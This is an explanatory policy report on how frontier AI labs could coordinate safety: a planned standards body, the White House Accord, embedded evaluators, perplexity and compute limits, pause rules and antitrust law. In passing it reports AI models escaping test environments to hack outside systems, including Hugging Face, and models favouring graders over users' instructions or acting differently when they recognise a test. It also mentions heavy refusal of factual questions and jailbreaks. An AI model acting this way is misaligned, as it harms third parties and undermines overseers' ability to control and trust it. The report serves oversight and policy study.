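Outsiders can tell little about the channel. In June, for example, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5. Both companies are Forum members, and members agreed to share this kind of flaw. The finding reached government officials, but it is unclear whether Amazon also reported it through the Forum.

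In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed so that testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Both companies published their results on 27 August 2025.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, refused less often but made more mistakes. The Claude models were good at keeping instructions secret, but weaker than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude to help with simulated misuse, such as requests about biological weapons. On most of Anthropic's tests, o3 behaved at least as well as the Claude models.

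A rival lab is a useful tester because it has built different tests and has no reason to overlook a flaw. Suppose each lab's tests catch 70% of serious flaws. Together, the two sets catch 91% if they miss flaws independently, but still only 70% if they miss the same ones.

The exercise also survived a dispute between the two companies. Around the start of August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but made an exception for safety evaluations. The tests covered only models already on sale, so they could not delay a launch, and neither company was obliged to repeat them. A standards body could make such tests routine and schedule them before release.

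### The planned Standards Authority

The idea came from the standards body that Demis Hassabis had proposed in July. He wanted industry to provide most of its funding, because it would have to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for large amounts of computing power.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already discussing common standards when Dario Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Sam Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call within nine hours, but their companies' earlier talks with Anthropic make these quick replies weaker evidence of a spontaneous change of mind. The talks don't show that the three companies had agreed on the essay or on any limit to the pace of development.

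OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Eight days later, Altman promised the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down and asked for common standards within and between countries, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Without such standards, other governments would have had trouble checking that promise.

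The companies first wanted a body under federal oversight, but Stan reports that this plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. By 24 September they were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or in early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

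The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan describes a body that would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. The plan did not specify how the body would punish a company that broke its rules.

Meta is not one of the three founders. It accepted outside auditing in principle when it signed the White House Accord at the end of September, but a company that picks its own auditor gives up less control than one that submits to tests written by its rivals. It is unclear whether Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or SpaceXAI would join. In early December, before the target date, it was also unclear whether the body had a chief executive or settled rules.

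### How it compares with FINRA

The labs followed the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit body that oversees American brokerage firms. Much of FINRA's power comes from federal law and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned in September |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal securities law; registration with the SEC | None |
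| Members | Compulsory for most firms that sell securities to the public | Three founders, all volunteers |
| Rules | The SEC has to approve most changes | The body sets its own |
| Funding | Mostly fees from member firms | Mostly industry, if it follows Hassabis's proposal |
| Board | More public members than industry members | Not known |
| Evidence | Can demand documents and testimony from members | Not known |
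| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion, bans on individuals | Not set out |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then to a federal court | Not known |

An industry body's power to enforce its standards depends mostly on compulsory membership. Suppose a lab can launch a model four weeks earlier by skipping a test, and each week is worth $200 million in profit, for a total of $800 million. If a voluntary body fines the lab $50 million, the lab can pay and still come out ahead, or resign and pay nothing. By contrast, a brokerage firm that leaves FINRA generally has to stop selling securities to the public.

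FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can afford to expel one. If the three founding labs shared the Standards Authority's costs equally, it would lose a third of its budget by expelling one of them. Its staff would know this when deciding whether a founder's model had failed a test.

Insurers and customers could help enforce a private body's standards. Insurers might charge more to cover a company without the body's certificate, and large customers or government buyers might refuse uncertified models. That would give a lab a commercial reason to stay in the body, but only if enough buyers insisted on certification and rivals outside the body could not undercut its members.

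Legal backing has a drawback in that Congress would probably have to put a federal agency above any AI standards body it gave power like FINRA's. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The labs originally wanted a standards body under a federal agency but could not get one.

Legal power does not guarantee good supervision either. In 2009, a committee reviewing FINRA's work found that its examiners had missed chances to uncover the Stanford fraud, a Ponzi scheme of about $7 billion. Examiners of frontier models would face a harder task, because even the developers have trouble measuring what their models can do.

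### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, President Trump and representatives of six companies signed a short document at the White House. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump had adopted for AI. The document's title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026), which quotes much of the text.

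The Accord asks each company to set up four layers of controls and audits:

| Layer | What the company undertakes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent unintended hacking | Which capabilities are too dangerous |
| Internal checking team | Make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that the company fixes any problems | Whether the team can overrule the people it checks |
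| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have someone independent assess whether the controls work | Who counts as independent, and how much they may see |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the control teams and auditors, receive their reports and make sure the company fixes problems | When the committee has to stop a model |

None of the layers has a deadline, so a company could appoint its first outside auditor in 2028 and still say that it had kept its word. The Accord also sets no penalty and appoints nobody to decide whether a company has complied. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Mascellino notes that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

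The accord doesn't limit the pace of development either, although the summit took place less than three weeks after Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for slower development. A company could double the speed of its research and still comply with every term. The auditors check whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed.

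The Accord is an explicit agreement among competitors, but no company's duties depend on what the others do. Each company is, in the Accord's words, "responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signatories' only joint activity is to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings could matter more than the four layers, because they bring Meta, xAI and Nvidia into discussions previously held among the three founders of the Standards Authority. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

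The promise to prevent unintended hacking is the most demanding, because it requires a result, not just a process. Anthropic, a signatory, had already reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without permission. Two other signatories, OpenAI and Meta, had disclosed tests in which models went beyond their intended limits.

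OpenAI's experience is a warning about the board committee. The company gave its board's safety committee an independent oversight role in September 2024, almost two years before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. It is unclear whether those warnings reached the committee. If they did, a committee alone was not enough. If they did not, the Accord could help by requiring control teams and auditors to report to directors as well as executives.

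Independence will also be hard to judge at a company with a dominant owner. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can decide who sits on its board.

The Accord probably changes less at Anthropic, which had promised 17 days earlier to admit outside evaluators, than at companies that had promised less. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks credited the president's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows for either reading because it leaves open whether the measures will later become laws or regulations.

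A public promise can also have some legal force without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory that advertised its compliance while ignoring the terms would risk FTC action. Vague terms reduce that risk because it is hard to prove that a company broke them.

### How the 2023 commitments fared

The Accord has a close precedent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and eight more companies followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* describes the first seven companies' pledges as non-binding and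 limited to future models stronger than those then available.

The companies made eight commitments, which included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights (the parameters a thief would need to run a model) and reporting publicly on what their models could do.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%.

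Scores were much lower for protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven companies got zero, and the other five averaged about 54%. Weak protection matters for restricted release because someone who steals a model's weights does not have to pass an identity check.

These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company might guard its weights well and say little about how, since details could help a thief. But a promise that outsiders cannot check does little to reassure a rival, even if the company keeps it. The study also cannot show how much difference the commitments made, because OpenAI might have done much of the same work without them.

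Some commitments were worded so loosely that they were hard to enforce, even through public criticism. The companies had promised to publish reports on significant new releases. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card, a document describing the model and its tests, about three weeks later. Critics considered this a broken promise, but Google could say that the full release had not happened yet.

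If the new Accord fares similarly, companies will probably set up the parts they can easily show the public, such as a board committee, and disclose much less about what auditors find. The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one way, because outside auditors are supposed to examine controls that a company keeps secret. Outsiders will benefit only if the auditors can publish something, and none of the four layers requires publication.

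### Should the industry write its own rules?

Dave Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself partly because Anthropic planned to sell shares while its chief executive was proposing rules for everyone. According to Basu, the company's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic therefore has equally good reasons to want safety rules and rules that protect its valuation.

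Other critics worry about who gets a say. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He did not object to guardrails, but asked who would write them, who could take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere has its own interest as a competitor of those labs, but the question is fair because the body has three founders and no known seats for the public. Giving outside members a majority on the board, as FINRA does, would address this concern better than any assurance from the labs.

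Evidence from the chemical industry supports the critics. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no real penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members did. Companies with poor records could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required. A frontier standards body would have far fewer members to monitor, which should make non-compliance harder to hide, but the study is a reason to settle the penalties before the launch.

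The main argument for starting anyway is that a voluntary body could begin work before a law took effect. Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December, and most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment. A voluntary body could also produce working tests and trained auditors that a later law could use. *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year*, a review of the 2023 commitments, reports a similar view from Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley. She argued that without comprehensive federal legislation, the best the country could do was demand that companies keep their promises.

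FINRA's own history offers some support. In the early 1930s, American investment bankers wrote a code of fair practice under a federal law that the Supreme Court struck down in 1935. In 1936 they formed a voluntary association, but it could not compel anyone. Two years later, Congress passed the Maloney Act, which gave such associations legal powers under SEC supervision, and FINRA's predecessor registered in 1939.

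Politicians could instead treat a voluntary scheme as a reason not to legislate. Suppose a law would take effect in 18 months and halve the monthly risk of a serious accident, while a voluntary body would cut that risk by 10% starting now. Over 18 months, the body's benefit adds up to 180 percentage points, or 10 for each month. Each month of delay to the law loses 40 points, the difference between a 50% cut and a 10% cut. The body therefore does more harm than good if it delays the law by more than four and a half months. If it cut the risk by 25%, that threshold would be 18 months.

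So a weak body is worth having only if it hardly slows legislation, and the evidence on this is mixed. Sacks's response to the Accord suggests that some officials consider the problem solved. The Future of Life Institute had seen this danger in June, when its president, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed Trump's executive order but warned that "voluntary frameworks are not enough", in *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026). But the labs planning the Standards Authority had first asked for federal oversight, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were still calling for a federal law after the Accord. The labs could make their support for federal oversight more credible by writing an end date into the body's rules, so that it has to seek legal backing or close.

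## Checking that companies keep their promises

The White House Accord asks each signatory to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. An auditor can confirm restraint only if the company has promised something measurable and lets the auditor measure it. The restraints of 2026 vary widely in how much an outsider can see.

| Restraint | What somebody has to check | What outsiders can see | What only the company can see |
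|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Who uses the model, and for what | Published rules, and the fate of their own application | Customer lists, logs and use by its own staff |
| Delayed release | When customers get the model | The launch date | When training ended, and what staff did with the model before launch |
| Less computing power for training | How many chips ran, for how long and on which job | Roughly how many chips a site holds | How it divides chips between training, research and customers |
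| Slower growth in capability | How much each model improves on the last | Scores of released models | Scores of unreleased models |

Computing power is especially hard to check from outside. The total number of operations in a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed they reach in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. Satellite images and power permits help an outsider estimate the number of chips, but not what the chips are doing. An outsider who knows only that between 20% and 80% of the site's chips were training this model would estimate between 0.6 and 2.5 × 10^26 operations.

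Outsiders have to take a company's word for a slowdown. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported by late September that they were slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. Nobody outside the two companies could tell how much either had slowed.

Testing finished models does not fill this gap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, as the Hugging Face incident did. It also argues that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

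### The first evaluators inside the labs

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces embedded evaluation of frontier developers back to March 2026, when an employee of METR, the non-profit that later analysed OpenAI's pretraining loss, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

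METR had also run a joint exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models produce before answering. An evaluator that works with several rivals can compare them without revealing one company's secrets to another. That could make it useful for a joint slowdown, in which each lab needs to know what the others are doing.

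On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a longer arrangement. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR publishes its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides what belongs in them. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish.

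Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". For this assessment, the company could redact any non-public information, a broader scope than the categories it had described in October. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

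A committee of the UK House of Commons asked about the missing evidence. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to supply the evidence because it could speed up other AI developers, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026). The letter summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing research, though with substantial uncertainty.

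Anthropic let METR publish this conclusion even though it was awkward for a company whose chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. That is some evidence that Anthropic does not use redactions to hide bad news. But readers and rivals still have to trust METR's judgment of ambiguous evidence. Anthropic's reason for secrecy will also apply to many checks on pacing, since a record of how fast a lab is improving may reveal how it does so.

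### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Ten days later, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI published the principles it wanted assessors to follow, including time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four can publish their findings, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

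| Evaluator and host | Scope | Access | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments of models and safety practices | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Ongoing | No veto; redactions in preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Four months | Two reports; no redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |
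| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Unclear | Subject to OpenAI's general rules |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests | Six weeks from early December | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
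| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Work alongside OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | Some findings; main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Some of the conditions limit what the public can learn. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitor was switched off for a week. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its own limits in this way essential to the deal.

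Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has tighter limits. It can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report can cover only released models. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the unredacted report, and Transluce can take complaints directly to the committee. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to employee-like access.

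Transluce's description supports the critics who think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers share this view. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which he thinks it may well do, but did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He welcomes all four choices but says Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. OpenAI could still do what Altman promised, since it and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027, after the pilot.

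None of the four agreements gives an evaluator the job of checking whether OpenAI has slowed down. METR comes closest, because it will examine records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It is unclear whether this is the run that OpenAI put on hold in August. METR will look for misbehaviour in the run, and would need a wider remit to report when the run started or how much computing power it used. METR has already assessed the pace of progress at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues list checking compliance with future pacing commitments as a possible use of embedded evaluators.

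It is also unclear how much notice either company would have to give before ending an arrangement early. Apollo's and Transluce's pilots expire on their own, and OpenAI can decide not to host another. Dario Amodei promised continuing access at Anthropic, but Gyges (2026) objected in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had there. The evaluators' main protection is publicity, because a lab that ended METR's access would have to explain why. But a lab might accept a week of bad press to avoid a damaging report.

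### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic has compared METR's team to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Both work on site, so they can see problems early and follow up on an odd answer the same day, but they have very different powers.

Charnock and colleagues cite 12 U.S.C. § 481, which lets federal examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner, or strike evidence from the report. If the examiners find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its managers. METR, by contrast, works at Anthropic by invitation and cannot demand documents or order the company to do anything.

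Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR shares a research centre with some lab staff. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company or depending on it financially, but not from having friends there. Few people understand frontier models, so a government agency would probably have the same difficulty at first.

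METR's arrangement is more open than bank supervision in one respect, because examiners' reports on banks are confidential. Bank supervisors can also fail despite their legal powers, as FINRA did in the Stanford case. The Federal Reserve's own review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in 2023. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

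A bank examiner can also compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum. Cotra, who worked on METR's analysis of pretraining loss, argues that frontier AI has nothing comparable. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and labs do not make structured claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. She thinks people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" as if the science were more advanced than it is. Her objection applies more to judgments about safety than to the simpler facts a pacing agreement needs, such as how many chips ran last month.

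Charnock and colleagues recommend several steps that would make the evaluators more like bank examiners. Evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Developers could redact only narrowly and would have to give reasons for refusing access. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, if other safeguards failed, to a government body. A company could adopt nearly all of these steps voluntarily, but only a law could stop it from dropping them later. Illinois's SB 315 already requires large frontier developers to retain an independent auditor every year, but it does not require permanent access. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

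### Perplexity as a speed limit

An evaluator with full access still needs a number to check. OpenAI's proposed capability limits would rely partly on perplexity. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. That is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.08 for a probability of one eighth. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over the whole text:

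perplexity = e^(average loss)

For a text of just those two tokens, the average loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Each fall of 0.1 in loss lowers perplexity by about 9.5%. For example, a loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, and a loss of 1.9 gives about 6.7.

OpenAI's main evidence for the measure is the record of its own models' loss, which it published on 22 November as *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In the same post, the company warned that AI could conceivably produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. A limit on perplexity would apply directly to such a rush. It would also be practical, because a lab can measure loss during training and stop before a model crosses the limit, while tests of dangerous skills often come too late for that.

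METR's analysis of OpenAI's figures shows how much such a limit might slow a lab. Suppose labs agreed to stop when loss on a common sample of code had fallen by another 0.1. At its pace before February 2026, OpenAI would have taken four and a half years to reach that limit. At the faster pace since then, it would take less than eight months. The labs would also need precise measurements, since an error of 0.01 would equal about three weeks of progress at the faster pace.

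Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

His point about capability already has some support, since broader indices showed no change to match the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss. Conversely, reinforcement learning and better tools can make a model far more useful without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

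A lab could game this test without much difficulty. For example, it could make a model spread its probabilities more evenly, which raises loss even if the model still ranks the same token first. It could also leave material resembling the test text out of training, so that the model scored badly on that text but well elsewhere. An embedded evaluator who could inspect the training code would have a good chance of noticing either trick, unlike someone who received only the final number.

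The hardest objection to answer is that a lab could shift to reinforcement learning without cheating. Once it reached the perplexity limit, it could put its spare chips into this stage of training, which the limit doesn't cover. This might make models less safe. Apollo Research's work with OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over users' instructions. OpenAI's plan would base limits only partly on perplexity, which leaves room for a second limit on reinforcement learning, but Altman and Greg Brockman did not propose one in their essay.

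Labs would also need to measure loss on the same text and in the same unit. Suppose one lab's tokens average four characters and another's average five, and both models have a loss of 0.5 per character. The models predict the text equally well, but their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5, and their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Measuring loss per character solves this. The text has to stay secret, because a model trained on it will predict it too well. OpenAI used its own code, which it is unlikely to share with Anthropic. An evaluator working inside several labs could keep a private sample and run the same measurement in each.

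### Limits on computing power or on tasks

Labs could instead limit the computing power that goes into training. A company knows how much it will use before a run begins, and an evaluator can check the figure against records of which jobs ran on which chips. The EU's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk. A fixed limit would become looser over time because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. If they halve the computing power needed for a given result every year, after three years the same limit allows the equivalent of eight times as much. The limit would have to fall each year just to hold capability steady, and faster if AI speeds up research. A company could also get around the limit by splitting a project into several runs, unless the rules counted them together.

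A limit on task performance, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level, targets the danger directly. But tests quickly become too easy to distinguish between models. GPT‑6 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Astra both had perfect scores on AISI's hardest cyber range. Scores also depend on the software around a model, called a "harness". Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, pointed out in October that a better harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, EconoTimes reports. A model that is under the limit in June might therefore exceed it in July with only a change of harness.

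Labs would find it harder to evade a combination of compute, perplexity and task performance than any one of these measures. Compute works best for planning a run, perplexity for monitoring pretraining, and task performance for deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to stop. But using all three leaves more room for argument when they disagree.

### What triggers a pause, what lifts it and who decides

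There has already been an argument of this kind over Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version of the same report the company put its central estimate just below 2 and added that it was plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

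This can happen without anyone being dishonest. If the estimate is 1.97 and its standard error is 0.2, the chance that the true value exceeds 2 is about 44%. A rule that triggers a pause "at a factor of 2" leaves unclear whether a 44% chance is enough. A better rule would set the required probability in advance. If labs agreed to pause once there was a 10% chance of having crossed 2, the trigger in this example would be an estimate of about 1.74, and Anthropic would have passed it.

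The condition for lifting a pause needs the same care. A fixed length, such as six months, is easy to check but isn't tied to whether the danger has passed. OpenAI promised to slow Astra until it had the right safeguards, which ties the end to safety but leaves "right" undefined. Labs could instead set a test, such as requiring a company's monitors to catch all 100 sabotage attempts that evaluators plant among its AI agents. Monitors that miss up to 3% of attempts could still get a perfect score, so the labs would have to decide whether that is good enough before they see the result.

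OpenAI decided for itself both when to slow Astra and when its safeguards were sufficient. A company knows its own model best, but it also has the most to lose by waiting. It would be reasonable to let any company start a pause by itself, since a false alarm mainly wastes time, but to require an outsider's agreement before it resumes. That outsider could be an embedded evaluator, a standards body or a government agency, as long as the company could not dismiss it during the pause. The rules would also have to cover a deadlock. If training resumes automatically after 30 days without a decision, the company has an incentive to stall. If the pause continues until everyone agrees, a slow or hostile reviewer can keep a lab idle indefinitely, so the company would need a way to appeal.

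## When antitrust law forbids cooperation

A joint pause with a fixed trigger, an outside checker and a rule for restarting would be more credible than any promise the labs made in 2026. But it would also be a detailed agreement among direct competitors to hold back their products, which American antitrust law normally forbids.

### Illegal in itself, or weighed case by case

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are among the few kinds that are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without considering the reasons behind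 them.

If two labs agree to test each other's models for jailbreaks, a court would probably apply the rule of reason. But an agreement that neither will release a new model before March limits output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output and never consider whether the models were dangerous.

That outcome is not certain. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court called limits on output ordinarily illegal per se, but applied the rule of reason to a cap on televised college football games because sports leagues cannot exist without some agreement among rivals. The Court still struck down the cap. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts may also avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement.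 This argument suits the labs better than the one in *NCAA*, because they can build models without agreeing to pause.

The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases. A private plaintiff who wins damages gets three times the loss. If 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month and an unlawful slowdown makes each subscription worth 5% less for a year, they lose $120 million and can recover $360 million. A court can make any one participating lab pay the full amount.

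### Safety as a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association's ethics code barred engineers from competing on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for buyers, so defendants cannot argue that competition itself is too dangerous in their industry.

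That is close to the labs' argument for a joint pause. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. A court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by test results, but no precedent guarantees it.

The labs would do better to describe safety as something buyers want. Buyers have trouble judging how safe a model is, so a common test could help competition by letting them compare products. This argument would support an agreement on how to test models, but it is much weaker support for an agreement to stop building them.

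### When similar conduct becomes an agreement

Section 1 applies only to joint action. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers sued regional phone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories. The subscribers quoted one chief executive as saying that entering a neighbour's territory might make a quick dollar, "but that doesn't make it right". The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because a complaint has to include facts that make an agreement plausible, and each company could have had its own reasons for staying out.

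Tacit coordination is therefore generally lawful under Section 1 if the companies have no understanding between them. Courts look for evidence of an understanding beyond the parallel conduct itself, such as private contacts or acts that would make no business sense for a company acting alone.

An agreement can also be unwritten or public. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court allowed the inference that they had agreed, because each took part knowing that the plan depended on the others. If a lab publicly proposed terms for a slowdown and its rivals then carried them out, the situation would be closer to this case than to *Twombly*.

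### The four versions of "Coordinated Pausing"

Alaga and Schuett's 2023 proposal for coordinated pauses has five steps:

1. Labs or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, pauses similar models and withholds related research.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own similar models.
4. The developers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
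5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

The legal risk comes mainly from step three, in which one lab stops work because of another lab's test result. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to arrange this, and Felstead considers how Section 1 would apply to each.

| Version | Why a lab would pause | Likely position under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
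| Pausing agreement | A contract with the other labs | Serious risk of being illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Its own contract with an auditor that all the labs use | Uncertain, with a better case for the rule of reason |
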